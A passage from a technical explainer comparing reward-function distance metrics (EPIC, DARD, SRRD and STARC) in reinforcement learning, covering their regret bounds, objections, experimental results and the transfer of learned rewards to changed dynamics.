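The true dynamics are rarely available outside a simulator, so the paper repeated the main comparison using neural networks to predict the next state. In Bouncing Balls, the distances changed by 0.002 or less. In Reacher, they barely changed under random coverage but fell by 0.03 to 0.04 under expert coverage. The distance for the regression reward, for example, fell from 0.184 to 0.143.

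The paper traces this fall to errors near the target, where an expert spends most of its time. The network overestimated small movements there and often predicted that the arm would end up outside the zone that earns the bonus. Rewards are easier to predict outside that zone, so the learned rewards seemed more accurate than they were.

Errors in the transition model can't create a distance between two rewards that differ only by shaping, because the shaping cancels for any T. But they can make different rewards look alike. For example, a model trained on ordinary driving may never predict a collision, so two rewards that differ only on collisions may appear equivalent. The difference will still show up if the coverage distribution itself contains collisions, since the transformed reward includes R(s, a, s′).

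DARD is also unreliable when all the transitions available from a state have nearly the same reward. In the paper's rerun of the PointMaze experiment, the DARD distance between the regression reward and the true reward was 0.195 under random coverage and 0.480 under expert coverage, 13 to 14 times the EPIC distances. When each time step was made five times as long, so that neighbouring transitions differed more, the DARD distances fell to 0.016 and 0.048.

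This happens because DARD compares each transition with its neighbours, which removes the large differences between distant parts of the maze. Suppose the true reward has a standard deviation of 0.3 across the maze but only 0.01 among the transitions available from one place, and the learned reward has independent errors of 0.01. Across the whole maze, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.9994 and the Pearson distance is 0.017. If only the differences between neighbours remain, the correlation is 0.71 and the distance is 0.38. These errors may do little harm to a policy because they average out over many steps.

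The choice between EPIC and DARD therefore depends partly on how the reward was made. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* also measured how much each distance varied between samples of the same size. EPIC varied more for the ordinary regression reward, and DARD varied more for the shuffled one. For the true reward with added noise, the two varied about equally.

### Objections to DARD

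Skalse and colleagues point out that nobody has proved a regret bound for DARD. They also object that its transformation does not, in general, produce a shaped version of the original reward. Potential shaping adds a function of s′ and a matching function of s, but the average of R(S′, A, S″) depends on s and s′ together. The transformed reward may therefore order policies differently from the original, and transforming it a second time may change it again.

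The two-room robot example from earlier sections confirms this. Under the true reward, staying left, crossing once and crossing endlessly have returns of 0, 8 and −5.26. Under the transformed reward, with D_A uniform and γ = 0.9, their returns are 2.75, 6.25 and −4.88. The three returns change by different amounts, whereas shaping would have changed them all by the same amount.

The same example shows that DARD, when computed with the paper's sampling formula, can't have a regret bound of the same form as EPIC's. The learned reward below assigns arbitrary values to impossible transitions, as a neural network might.

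| Transition | True reward | Learned reward | Transformed version of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, stay, left | 0 | 0.9 | 0.275 |
| left, cross, right | −1 | −1.9 | −0.275 |
| right, stay, right | 1 | 0.1 | 0.725 |
| right, cross, left | 0 | 0.9 | −0.725 |
| left, stay, right (impossible) | 0 | −2 | not in D |
| left, cross, left (impossible) | 0 | −2 | not in D |
| right, stay, left (impossible) | 0 | 2 | not in D |
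| right, cross, right (impossible) | 0 | 2 | not in D |

Transitions that start in the right room have an average learned reward of 0.5. The average of R(S′, A, S″) is (−2 − 2 + 0.1 + 0.9)/4 = −0.75. The transformed value for staying in the right room is therefore 0.1 + 0.45 − 0.5 + 0.675 = 0.725, the same as for the true reward.

The two rewards agree in this way on all four possible transitions, so their DARD distance is 0 even when D covers all four equally. But DARD has removed a real difference between them along with the shaping. The best policy under the learned reward is to stay left, which has a normalised regret of 0.60, and the EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.63.

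Impossible transitions can also make equivalent rewards look different. Skalse and colleagues construct a three-state environment in which every action leads from the first state to the second, the second to the third, and the third back to the first. Two rewards are 0 on all these transitions. On impossible transitions, one is 1 for the first action and the other is 1 for the second. No policy receives these nonzero rewards, yet the DARD distance is positive. With uniform distributions and γ = 0.9, it is about 0.998, almost the maximum.

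The result in this case depends on the distribution used to compute the correlation. Skalse and colleagues draw states and actions independently, which includes impossible transitions in the calculation. The original definition uses a joint coverage distribution, which can come from recordings. On recordings from the three-state environment, both transformed rewards are 0 everywhere, so the distance is undefined.

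But the objection still holds under the original definition. In the two-room example, the extra reward of one million for "left, stay, right", which no policy collects, lowers the transformed reward of every transition into the right room by 225,000. With D uniform over the four possible transitions, the DARD distance between the original and the altered copy is 0.84, larger than EPIC's 0.69.

Yu and colleagues describe DARD as more predictive and accurate than EPIC. The Bouncing Balls and Reacher results support this claim for learned rewards in environments where neighbouring transitions differ enough, but it doesn't seem to hold more generally. When Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of randomly generated rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. Those rewards were not learned from training data, so no transitions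 could fall outside that data, and DARD's main advantage could not appear.

### Missing transitions leave shaping behind

So far, the user could query the reward of any transition, even if the answer was unreliable. The user may instead have only a dataset of recorded transitions and their rewards. Nyanhongo and colleagues use the term "transition sparsity" for when a sample contains only a minority of the conceivable transitions. This can happen because few transitions were recorded or because the environment rules most of them out.

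Missing transitions cause an error in the usual way of estimating EPIC. To find the average reward for leaving s, the program adds up the rewards for going from s to each state in a batch and divides by the size of the batch. A missing transition adds nothing to the sum but still counts in the division. If only a share v of the transitions is present, subtracting the average removes only that share of the potential Φ(s). For example, if Φ(s) is 20 and v is 1/4, the correction removes 5 and leaves −15 of shaping in the canonical reward. Nyanhongo and colleagues call this remainder residual shaping. It varies from one transition to another, so it affects the correlation.

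They demonstrate this with eight states, one action and a reward of 1 for every transition. They add shaping with random potentials between −20 and 20, set γ to 0.5, and compute EPIC's canonical reward for a single transition 1,000 times. All these shaped rewards are equivalent, so the canonical value should always be the same.

| Share of transitions missing | Standard deviation of EPIC's canonical value |
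|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| About 33% | 2.84 |
| About 77% | 7.36 |

The average stays near the correct value of 0 in all three cases, but this doesn't help a user who has only one dataset. With 77% missing, the typical error is more than seven times the size of the original reward. The values from DARD and SRRD were less spread out.

Dividing by the number of transitions actually found removes Φ(s) completely, but still leaves the average potential of the next states in the data, which differs from one starting state to another. In the experiments of Nyanhongo and colleagues, estimates made this way were generally more accurate than the usual ones at low coverage.

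### The extra terms in SRRD

SRRD builds its averages from states that follow one another in the data. It uses six sets of states:

- S₁ contains the states that follow s′.
- S₂ contains the states that follow s, leaving out terminal states, where an episode ends.
- S₃ contains every state from which a recorded transition starts.
- S₄ contains every state that follows a state in S₃.
- S₅ contains the states that follow those in S₁.
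- S₆ contains the states that follow those in S₂.

The derivation has three steps.

1. Take the general form of EPIC and DARD, but use these sets: R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄)]. The potentials of s and s′ cancel. What remains is the average of γ²Φ(S₁) − γ²Φ(S₄) + γΦ(S₃) − γΦ(S₂).
2. Remove these four potentials by adding four more rewards, one for leaving each set. Each new reward cancels one potential but brings in another, that of the state where it ends.
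3. Choose the end states so that the new potentials cancel in pairs. The transitions from S₁ and S₄ both end in S₅, and those from S₂ and S₃ both end in S₆.

The result is

C_SRRD(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

The SRRD distance is the Pearson distance between two rewards in this form. Six of the eight terms use transitions from states to their own successors, which the data are relatively likely to contain. For the other two terms, from S₃ to S₆ and from S₄ to S₅, many pairs may be missing. But S₃ contains all of S₂, and S₄ contains all of S₁, so the data should contain at least some of the transitions these terms need.

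No term depends on s and s′ together, which avoids one of the objections to DARD. The result is still a shaped version of the original reward only if the functions of s and s′ match, which they do when S₃ and S₄ have the same distribution. In short episodes the distributions may differ, because the initial state may have no predecessor in the data and a terminal state has no successor.

The extra terms in SRRD require many more reward evaluations. With 100 transitions to canonicalise and a batch of 100 state-action pairs, EPIC needs about 10,000 evaluations and SRRD about a million. With the batches of 32,768 from the PointMass experiment, EPIC would need about a billion and SRRD about 35 trillion. Nyanhongo and colleagues still regard SRRD as scalable, and they leave STARC metrics out of their experiments because those require value estimates.

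### The error and regret theorems

Nyanhongo and colleagues compare how much shaping each method can leave behind. Let M be the largest absolute potential and Z the largest absolute value of the unshaped reward. They define the relative shaping error as the residual shaping that affects the correlation, divided by an upper limit on the size of the canonical reward. The bounds are

- M/(3Z) for SRRD,
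- 2M/(3Z) for DARD,
- M/Z for EPIC.

The theorem applies to two equivalent rewards sampled on the same transitions. It assumes that the data contain nearly all the transitions needed between states and their own successors. This assumption favours SRRD, because most of its terms use such transitions.

The ranking also doesn't show that SRRD removes more shaping than the other two methods. The proof bounds the worst-case residual shaping by 2M for all three. The final bounds differ only because the proof then divides by 6Z for SRRD, 3Z for DARD and 2Z for EPIC, where the coefficient of Z is the number of reward terms still present. A method with more terms therefore gets a better bound even if it leaves just as much shaping. Nyanhongo and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is conservative and that the methods may not follow this order in practice, so the case for SRRD depends mainly on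 the experiments.

The constant in SRRD's regret bound is twice EPIC's because its canonical reward has eight terms instead of four. The proof assumes that S₃ and S₄ have the same distribution, which makes canonicalisation a form of shaping. Like EPIC's proof, it relies on the geometric formula.

A more serious limitation is that the regret theorem applies only to the exact SRRD distance, which requires the reward of every transition in the formula. With an incomplete dataset, the user can only estimate this distance. The theorem on shaping errors covers the estimate but doesn't bound regret.

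### Experiments with incomplete samples

Nyanhongo and colleagues first tested whether each method could recognise equivalent rewards from partial data. They used a 20-by-20 grid and a grid version of Bouncing Balls. In each trial they created a reward and a shaped copy, with shaping between one and five times as large as the reward. The two were equivalent, so the correct distance was always 0. They sampled the two separately with a random policy and measured the distance on the transitions that both samples contained.

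When 10% of moves were random jumps, SRRD approached 0 at lower coverage than DARD, and DARD generally did better than EPIC. The gaps narrowed as the samples grew. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, coverage stayed below 10% however much data there was. In this setting, EPIC did hardly better than the plain Pearson distance without canonicalisation, and SRRD clearly did better than all the other distances.

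These results depend on the rewards differing only by shaping. When the researchers added random noise of up to five times the largest reward, all three methods performed about as badly as the plain Pearson distance. Some decline is appropriate, because the noise made the rewards no longer equivalent.

Missing rewards can also be predicted from the ones in the data. This helped when the reward was a polynomial function of the state and action, but made the distances worse when the reward was random or sinusoidal. SRRD was also the best of the three with predicted rewards, probably because it needs fewer of them.

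The second main experiment used the distances to identify agents. The researchers computed several rewards for each agent's behaviour, some from hand-written rules or game scores and others with three inverse reinforcement learning methods. A classifier then assigned each new reward to the agent whose known rewards were nearest. The experiment covered seven domains, including StarCraft II, robot manipulation and hospital records, with four types of reward in each, for a total of 28 comparisons.

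SRRD had the highest accuracy in 23 of them. Its accuracy was on average 3.8 percentage points higher than EPIC's and 3.6 points higher than DARD's. The improvement was statistically significant in 22 comparisons with EPIC and 24 with DARD. Some of the gains were large. On one type of inferred reward in a drone combat game, for example, SRRD reached 78.3%, against 65.1% for DARD and 63.7% for EPIC. DARD was slightly ahead in other cases, such as a different type of inferred reward in StarCraft II.

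This is good evidence that SRRD groups similar rewards better than the other two. But a classifier depends only on the relative order of the distances, and the experiment didn't measure regret. A user who wants to know whether a learned reward is close enough to the true one needs an accurate distance.

A smaller test suggests that it may not be. The test compared two shaped samples of one reward, inferred from an agent that tends to move diagonally across a 15-by-15 grid. Samples that differ only by shaping should be at distance 0. The SRRD distance was about 0.58 even with all feasible transitions included, which is closer to the value for unrelated rewards than to 0. It ranged from 0.56 to 0.64 depending on which policy collected the data. The highest values came from policies that kept to one side of the grid and covered only 11% to 14% of the feasible transitions. EPIC and DARD did worse,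 with distances between 0.63 and 0.70.

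## STARC metrics and two-sided regret bounds

EPIC, DARD and SRRD are designed to remove potential shaping from a reward, but they leave S′-redistribution in place. *A general framework for reward function distances* criticises EPIC and DARD for considering only some of the relevant transformations. Skalse and colleagues built on this criticism to define a family of distances called STARC metrics (Standardised Reward Comparison), which remove both potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Each STARC metric is defined for one environment, with fixed dynamics and a fixed discount factor, and is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order in that environment.

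### The three steps

A STARC metric needs a way to measure the length of a reward, called a norm. A norm is positive for everything except zero, doubles when the reward doubles, and obeys the triangle inequality. The distance between two rewards then takes three steps:

1. **Canonicalise.** Apply a linear function c that changes each reward only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Two rewards must get the same canonical version if and only if they differ by nothing else.
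2. **Normalise.** Divide c(R) by its length n(c(R)), where n is a norm on the canonical rewards. If c(R) is zero everywhere, leave it alone. Call the result s(R).
3. **Measure.** The distance is d(R₁, R₂) = m(s(R₁), s(R₂)), where m is a norm of the difference or any metric that stays within constant factors of one.

Because of the exception in the second step, the distance is defined even for a reward that consists only of shaping, for which EPIC is undefined.

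Skalse and colleagues give two main ways to canonicalise. Value-adjusted levelling (VAL) uses a fixed policy π and its value function V(s), the expected return from state s when the agent follows π:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ is drawn from the true dynamics. Averaging over S′ removes redistribution. Shaping with a potential Φ lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so the two value terms cancel it. The policy doesn't have to be a good one, but it must be the same for both rewards.

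The minimal-L2 form of R is the unique reward with the smallest Euclidean length among all those that shaping and redistribution can produce from R. Skalse and Abate combine this form with half the Euclidean distance to get a standard STARC metric that ranges from 0 to 1. The minimal form is convenient for proofs but hard to compute, whereas VAL can be estimated in large environments, as Skalse and colleagues note.

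The table shows both forms for the two-room robot, comparing the true reward R with the learned reward that omits the penalty for crossing. VAL uses a policy that acts at random.

| State and action | R | Learned | VAL, R | VAL, learned | Minimal, R | Minimal, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, stay | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.225 | 0.028 | −0.249 |
| left, cross | −1 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.225 | −0.475 | −0.224 |
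| right, stay | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.725 | 0.972 | 0.749 |
| right, cross | 0 | 0 | −0.95 | −0.725 | −0.525 | −0.276 |

With Euclidean length and half the Euclidean distance, the two rewards are 0.18 apart under both forms. The extra million for "left, stay, right", which distorted EPIC and DARD, affects neither form. VAL gives an impossible transition the same value as the possible transition with the same state and action, while the minimal form gives it 0.

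### The angle between two rewards

Each policy's occupancy measure is a point with one coordinate for each transition. The points for all policies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, whose corners correspond to policies that never choose at random. In the two-room example, with the robot starting on the left, the polytope is a triangle with corners at "stay left", "cross once, then stay" and "keep crossing".

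Expected return is the inner product of occupancy and reward, so a policy's return measures how far its occupancy lies in the direction of the reward. Any part of the reward at right angles to the triangle adds the same amount to every policy's return, so we can discard it by projecting the reward onto the plane of the triangle. The result is the minimal-L2 form, because the rewards that give every policy the same return are exactly the combinations of shaping and redistribution.

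Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use the angle between two projected rewards as their distance, which is an instance of a STARC metric. (They write that the projection goes onto the span of the occupancy set. It has to go onto the directions parallel to the set, as Skalse and Abate specify, or adding a constant to a reward could change the angle.)

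The angle between the robot's two rewards is about 21 degrees, and half the Euclidean distance between the normalised rewards is the sine of half that angle, 0.18. Two rewards order all policies identically at 0 degrees and in reverse at 180 degrees. At any angle in between, some direction across the polytope lowers the true return without changing the learned one. The edge from "stay left" to "keep crossing" is one such direction, since both policies have a learned return of 0 but the true return falls by 5.26.

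### Soundness, completeness and uniqueness

Skalse and colleagues call a distance d sound if there is a positive constant U such that, for all rewards R₁ and R₂ and all policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

The left side is the true return lost by moving from π₁ to a policy whose return under the learned reward R₂ is at least as high. The bracketed term is the gap between the best and worst true returns.

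A distance is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for all R₁ and R₂, some pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

A complete distance must also be zero between two rewards that each give all policies the same return.

Let W(R₁, R₂) be the worst-case normalised regret, the largest loss over all such pairs of policies divided by the gap in true returns. When the gap is not zero, the two definitions together say that

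L · d(R₁, R₂) ≤ W(R₁, R₂) ≤ U · d(R₁, R₂).

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric is both sound and complete, so a small distance is sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret.

W covers more than the result of successful training. In the two rooms, a fully trained agent has no regret, but W is 5.26/13.26, or about 0.40, because the agent could switch from staying left to crossing endlessly. A positive STARC distance guarantees that some such harmful switch exists, but it may never occur in training. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong and suggest that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

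The proof of soundness starts like the proofs of EPIC's bounds. If two standardised rewards differ by at most h on any transition, switching to a policy with a higher return under the learned reward loses at most 2h/(1 − γ) under the standardised true reward. The difference h is at most a constant times d. Multiplying by n(c(R₁)) then restores the original units. This factor is at most a constant times the gap between the best and worst returns, because that gap is a norm on the canonical rewards.

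For the standard STARC metric, the regret is at most 4 · n(c(R₁)) · d/(1 − γ). In the two rooms, this bound is about 8.7 and the largest regret is 5.26, so the bound is reasonably tight.

The proof of completeness uses the geometric picture. Within its own plane, the polytope contains a small ball, and we can choose two opposite points on this ball whose policies have the same learned return. If the angle between the projected rewards is θ, the true returns of these policies differ by the ball's diameter times the length of the projected true reward times sin θ. The rest of the proof shows that a larger STARC distance forces a larger angle.

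Uniqueness follows because, if d and d′ are both sound and complete, then L · d ≤ W ≤ U′ · d′. So d is at most U′/L times d′, and the same argument in reverse bounds d′ by a multiple of d. Skalse and colleagues conclude that one should not expect to improve substantially on STARC metrics. This is true only up to constant factors, which can be large. Two equivalent metrics can also differ on which of two learned rewards is closer to the true one.

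### Why EPIC fails both tests

EPIC's regret bound contains the length of the true reward instead of the gap in true returns, and this length can be very large even when the gap is small.

For example, the rewards R and −R in the two rooms order policies in opposite ways. Adding 1,000 to both for the transition "left, stay, right", which never happens, changes no returns, so W is still 1. But the shared 1,000 now dominates both rewards, and with all eight transitions equally likely, the EPIC distance falls from 1 to 0.0017. A larger bonus brings the distance as close to 0 as we like, so no constant U can work. EPIC's own bound still holds because the length of the reward has grown to about 354, but it now allows a regret of about 760 in an environment where the largest possible loss is 13.26.

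Leaving impossible transitions out of the coverage distribution doesn't solve this problem. The earlier lift goes up with probability 3/4, so adding 1,000 to the reward for going up and subtracting 3,000 from the reward for going down leaves the expected reward unchanged. Both outcomes occur in ordinary recordings, and these large numbers would dominate a comparison of any two rewards that shared them.

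The final step of the soundness proof fails for EPIC. In the two-room example, a reward has eight dimensions, and removing shaping leaves six. Only two of those affect the returns. The gap in returns is zero along the other four, so it is not a norm on EPIC's canonical rewards and cannot bound their length.

EPIC is incomplete for a related reason. Suppose one reward function gives 1 when action a₁ leads from state s₁ back to s₁ and 0.5 when it leads to s₂, while another swaps these two values. Both give 0 for every other transition. Under any dynamics, the average reward for taking a₁ in s₁ is positive under both functions or zero under both. Nothing else earns a reward, so both functions rank policies identically, with those that take a₁ in s₁ more often ranked higher when the average is positive. Yet with two states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and uniform distributions, their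 EPIC distance is 0.36. Skalse and colleagues use a pair of this kind to show that EPIC cannot give a lower bound for almost any definition of regret.

### The case for each way of dividing regret

Skalse and colleagues argue for dividing the loss by the gap in returns between the best and worst policies, because a loss is hard to judge without knowing how much there was to lose. If that gap is barely more than ε, a policy that loses ε is almost as bad as the worst one, however long the reward is. Dividing by the length of a long reward would make the same loss look negligible.

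Gleave and colleagues want EPIC to give a bound that holds in unseen environments. This favors using the length, which requires only the reward and a coverage distribution, over the gap in returns, which depends on the environment. They also argue that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in arbitrary environments. For example, if the next state is random regardless of the agent's action and rewards depend only on states, every policy has the same expected return, so regret is zero for any pair of rewards. Completeness is therefore a reasonable requirement only for a fixed environment, which is how Skalse and colleagues define it.

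Normalising by the gap can also exaggerate a loss. If the true reward is in pounds and policies earn from £1,000,000 to £1,000,001, choosing the worst policy instead of the best gives a normalised regret of 1 but loses only £1. Absolute regret is more useful when the units are meaningful, but learned rewards usually have an arbitrary scale. For someone evaluating a learned reward in a known environment, normalising by the gap is the better choice.

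### Coverage in the constants

The definition of a STARC metric doesn't include a coverage distribution, but it allows any norm, including one that weights transitions by how often they appear in a dataset. Coverage can therefore still affect the constants in the regret bounds.

In the earlier three-action example, the learned reward is correct about the first two actions but ranks the third, which is the worst, first. With equal weights, the angle between the rewards is 120 degrees and the distance is 0.866. If the third action instead has weight ε and the other two share the rest equally, the distance becomes 3√ε/√(1 + 9ε), or about 3√ε when ε is small. This weighted distance is also a STARC metric as long as ε is positive, because the weighted length is then a norm. With only one state, canonicalising means subtracting a constant, and the weighted average is a valid choice. The result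 equals the EPIC distance.

W is 1 here because moving from the first action to the third loses everything, so soundness requires U to be at least 1 divided by the distance, or about 1/(3√ε).

| ε | Distance | Smallest U that this pair allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (equal weights) | 0.866 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.688 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.287 | 3.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.094 | 10.6 |
| 0.00001 | 0.009 | 105 |

The theorem holds in every row, but U grows without limit as ε approaches 0. Up to a constant factor, no other pair of rewards on these three actions requires U to grow faster. The largest difference between the standardised rewards is at most 2/√ε times the distance, and the proof of soundness then shows that U = 2/√ε is sufficient for every such pair when ε is at most 1/3. At ε = 0 the weighted length ignores the third action, so it is no longer a norm and the guarantee no longer holds.

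The lower bound weakens as well. Suppose the true rewards of the three actions are 1, 0 and 10, and the learned rewards are 0, 1 and 10. Both reward functions give the third action the highest reward, and W is only 0.19. The distance is 0.09 with equal weights but 0.86 at ε = 0.001, because the third action then gets almost no weight. If the shared reward of 10 grows slowly enough as ε shrinks, W approaches 0 while the distance approaches 1, so L must also approach 0.

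Equal weights are not safe in every environment either. Suppose the agent's first move takes it to state X with probability 0.001 and to state Y otherwise, whatever it does. It then chooses between two actions, and the episode ends. The true reward for the two actions is 1 and −1 in X, and 0.1 and −0.1 in Y. The learned reward is the same in X but swaps the two actions in Y. With VAL, a random policy and equal weights, the distance is only 0.10 because the larger rewards in X dominate. But the agent nearly always arrives in Y, and W is 1, so U must be at least 10.

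Dividing by the gap in returns instead of the Euclidean length would help in this example, raising the distance from 0.10 to about 0.70 if we count each state and action once and ignore discounting. However, computing the gap requires finding the best and worst policies under each reward, and these distances are meant to avoid that training.

VAL can sometimes make up for missing coverage. If π chooses uniformly in the three-action example, VAL subtracts the unweighted average of the three rewards, which is 0 for the true reward and 1 for the learned one. The canonical rewards for the first two actions are then 1 and 0 under the true reward, and 0 and −1 under the learned one. The original rewards differ only on the third action, but that error shifts the average, so a comparison on the first two actions alone gives a distance of 0.71. With 100 actions, the same error would shift the average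 by only 0.03. The user must also be able to query the third action's reward to compute the average.

This works only without recentring. Skalse and colleagues also suggest estimating the distance in large environments with the Pearson distance, which subtracts the average under the coverage distribution. They require that distribution to give every transition a positive probability, but the distribution of transitions recorded from a policy seldom does.

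### Correlation with regret in random environments

The earlier comparison of EPIC and DARD on 49,152 pairs of random rewards was part of a larger test, in which Skalse and colleagues compared 223 pseudometrics, including regret itself. The environments had 32 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and random dynamics in which most transitions were very unlikely. Two random rewards are usually almost unrelated, so the researchers generated rewards at 16 steps between each random pair to get a range of distances.

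The STARC experiments measured regret by finding an optimal policy for each reward, calculating its normalised regret under the other reward, and averaging the two results. This average differs from W in the theorems, which covers every pair of policies.

The pseudometrics combined six ways to canonicalise with different norms for normalising and for measuring distance. These included the L2 norm and the L1 norm, which adds up absolute values. Some versions weighted each transition by its probability under the dynamics. The table shows the correlation with regret, and its last two columns cover every combination that included normalisation.

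| Canonicalisation | L2 for both | L1 for both | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.633 | −0.048 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.830 | 0.052 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.861 | 0.095 |
| Smallest reward reachable by shaping alone | 0.778 | 0.815 | 0.815 | 0.489 |
| VAL without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.800 | 0.876 | −0.044 |
| VAL (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.707 |

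VAL beat EPIC in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms. With L2 for both steps, EPIC's distance accounts for about 61% of the variance in regret and VAL's for 73%, rising to 76% with L1. Reducing unexplained variance from 39% to 24% seems worthwhile if it takes little extra computation, though Nyanhongo and colleagues call the improvement marginal.

Part of the improvement comes from the norms. The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a version of VAL that removes only shaping and so is not a STARC metric. It measured the distance with a weighted L1 norm, which ignores impossible transitions. DARD reached 0.861 with the same norms, slightly more than VAL with L2. Skalse and colleagues suggest that this weighting may act much like removing S′-redistribution. VAL's clearest advantage is that it never did badly when rewards were normalised, whereas a poor choice of norms made the EPIC version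 almost useless. Without normalisation, no version had a correlation above 0.333, and VAL's was at most 0.171.

The experiment computed the distances from complete reward tables, so it can't show how the metrics behave when transitions are missing or rarely sampled. It also left out the minimal-L2 form, which required too much computation.

### Reacher and the cost of value estimates

Skalse and colleagues also estimated a STARC metric in Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous states and actions. The true reward penalised large actions and distance to the target. They used VAL with a random policy, estimated that policy's value function with a neural network, and used the L2 norm. This version of the distance runs from 0 to 2, and unrelated rewards are about 1.41 apart.

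| Reward compared with the true one | Expected relation | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| The true reward with random shaping | Equivalent (distance 0) | 0.90 |
| The true reward plus a less important second target | Similar | 1.26 |
| Random | Unrelated | 1.38 |
| Minus the true reward | Opposite (distance 2) | 1.71 |

The estimated distances are in the correct order, which Skalse and colleagues consider enough for ranking rewards. But the distances are far too large, which they attribute to noise, since noise always adds to a sum of absolute values. A distance of 0.90 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.60, when the correlation should be 1, and the reward with a second target is hardly closer than a random one. These estimates are too inaccurate to use in a regret bound.

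Errors in the value function are a likely source of the noise. If the estimate of V is wrong by e(s), the canonical reward contains an extra γe(s′) − e(s), which is a potential-shaping term. This term doesn't change how the canonical reward orders policies, but it changes the distance. Different errors for the two rewards can increase the distance between equivalent rewards, and a large error shared by both can shrink the distance between different rewards.

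Nyanhongo and colleagues object to the amount of computation these value functions require. Small environments require an iterative calculation over states and actions, and large ones require a neural network. They find this "somewhat contradictory" in a method for comparing rewards directly, because evaluating a policy can take about as much computation as learning one.

Skalse and colleagues point out that a single fixed policy, such as one that acts at random, is enough. Evaluating a fixed policy is easier than training one, because the user doesn't have to search for a better policy or collect new data as it improves. The same trajectories can also be used for every reward in the comparison, although each reward needs its own value function. The objection is strongest in small environments, where finding an optimal policy takes little compute anyway. In large ones, the Reacher result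 suggests that accuracy is a bigger problem than compute.

Skalse and colleagues also suggest computing V in a different environment, where it is easier to calculate. Shaping still cancels there, but redistribution may not. In the lift example, one reward gives 4 for going up and an equivalent one gives 12 for going down. If the lift in the easier environment always goes up, the ride has a value of 4 under the first reward and 0 under the second. To make redistribution cancel, the user would first have to replace each reward with its average over next states under the true dynamics.

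Someone who has only recordings can't run a random policy, but can use the policy that made the recordings as the fixed policy. Its value function V depends only on the transitions the policy makes, so a false reward it never reaches has no effect on V.

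## Rewards carried over to different dynamics or discounting

People often learn a reward in one environment to use it in another. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of learning a reward from a car in one city and using it to train a different car in another city. A STARC distance computed with the first city's dynamics and discount factor gives no guarantee for the second city.

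Suppose an agent decides once whether to accept a gamble. Declining earns 0, and accepting leads to state x or state y with equal probability. The true reward for accepting is 1 in either case, while the learned reward is 1 + t for reaching x and 1 − t for reaching y. Accepting has an expected reward of 1 under both reward functions, so they differ only by S′-redistribution and their STARC distance is 0.

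Now suppose x becomes 40% likely. The true value of accepting is still 1, but the learned value is

0.4(1 + t) + 0.6(1 − t) = 1 − 0.2t.

At t = 10 this is −1. An agent trained on the learned reward declines and loses 1, which is the whole gap between the best and worst policies. The two rewards now rank the policies in opposite orders, so their STARC distance under the new odds is 1.

| Learned reward at x and y | Learned value, x at 50% | x at 49.9% | x at 40% |
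|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 (t = 1) | 1 | 0.998 | 0.8 |
| 11 and −9 (t = 10) | 1 | 0.98 | −1 |
| 1,001 and −999 (t = 1,000) | 1 | −1 | −199 |

The agent makes the wrong choice once the probability of x has fallen by more than 1/(2t), so any decrease, however small, reverses the decision if t is large enough.

If the new environment's dynamics are known, the STARC distance can be computed with them, as Skalse and colleagues recommend. In the gamble, this means using 40% for x, which correctly gives a distance of 1 at t = 10. This doesn't help if nobody can sample from the new environment, or if the reward has to work in environments that nobody has listed.

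### Two theorems on small changes

Skalse and Abate show that the gamble is an instance of a general problem with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. This requires a model of how the demonstrator's behaviour depends on its reward. In the three standard models, the demonstrator is optimal, chooses better actions exponentially more often (Boltzmann rationality), or maximises its return plus a bonus for acting randomly (maximal causal entropy).

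Under all three models, S′-redistribution and potential shaping leave the demonstrator's behaviour unchanged. Many rewards therefore fit the same demonstrations, and collecting more demonstrations doesn't help distinguish them. With Boltzmann-rational or entropy-maximising demonstrators, this ambiguity is harmless in the original environment, because all the rewards that fit have a STARC distance of 0 from one another.

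The first theorem is that, for any policy the demonstrator might show, the set of all rewards that fit it under the original dynamics has diameter 1 under any other dynamics. The diameter is the supremum of the distances between pairs of rewards in the set, and 1 is the largest value the standard STARC distance can take. The result holds even if the change in dynamics is arbitrarily small and affects only one state.

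The reason is the same as in the gamble. Let D be a redistribution that averages zero under the old dynamics but not under the new ones. If a reward R fits the demonstrations, so do R + kD and R − kD for any number k. As k grows, the kD terms outweigh R, and under the new dynamics the two rewards get closer to being exact opposites.

Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a grid that wraps around at the edges. In the original environment the agent slips, so trying to move right takes it right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and likewise for the other directions. In the new environment it always moves as intended. One reward gives 1 for each of the three rightward moves and −1 for each of the three leftward moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery grid, trying to go right earns an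 average of 1 under both rewards. Without slipping, going right still earns 1 under the first reward, but it earns −1 under the second, which gives 1 for going left instead.

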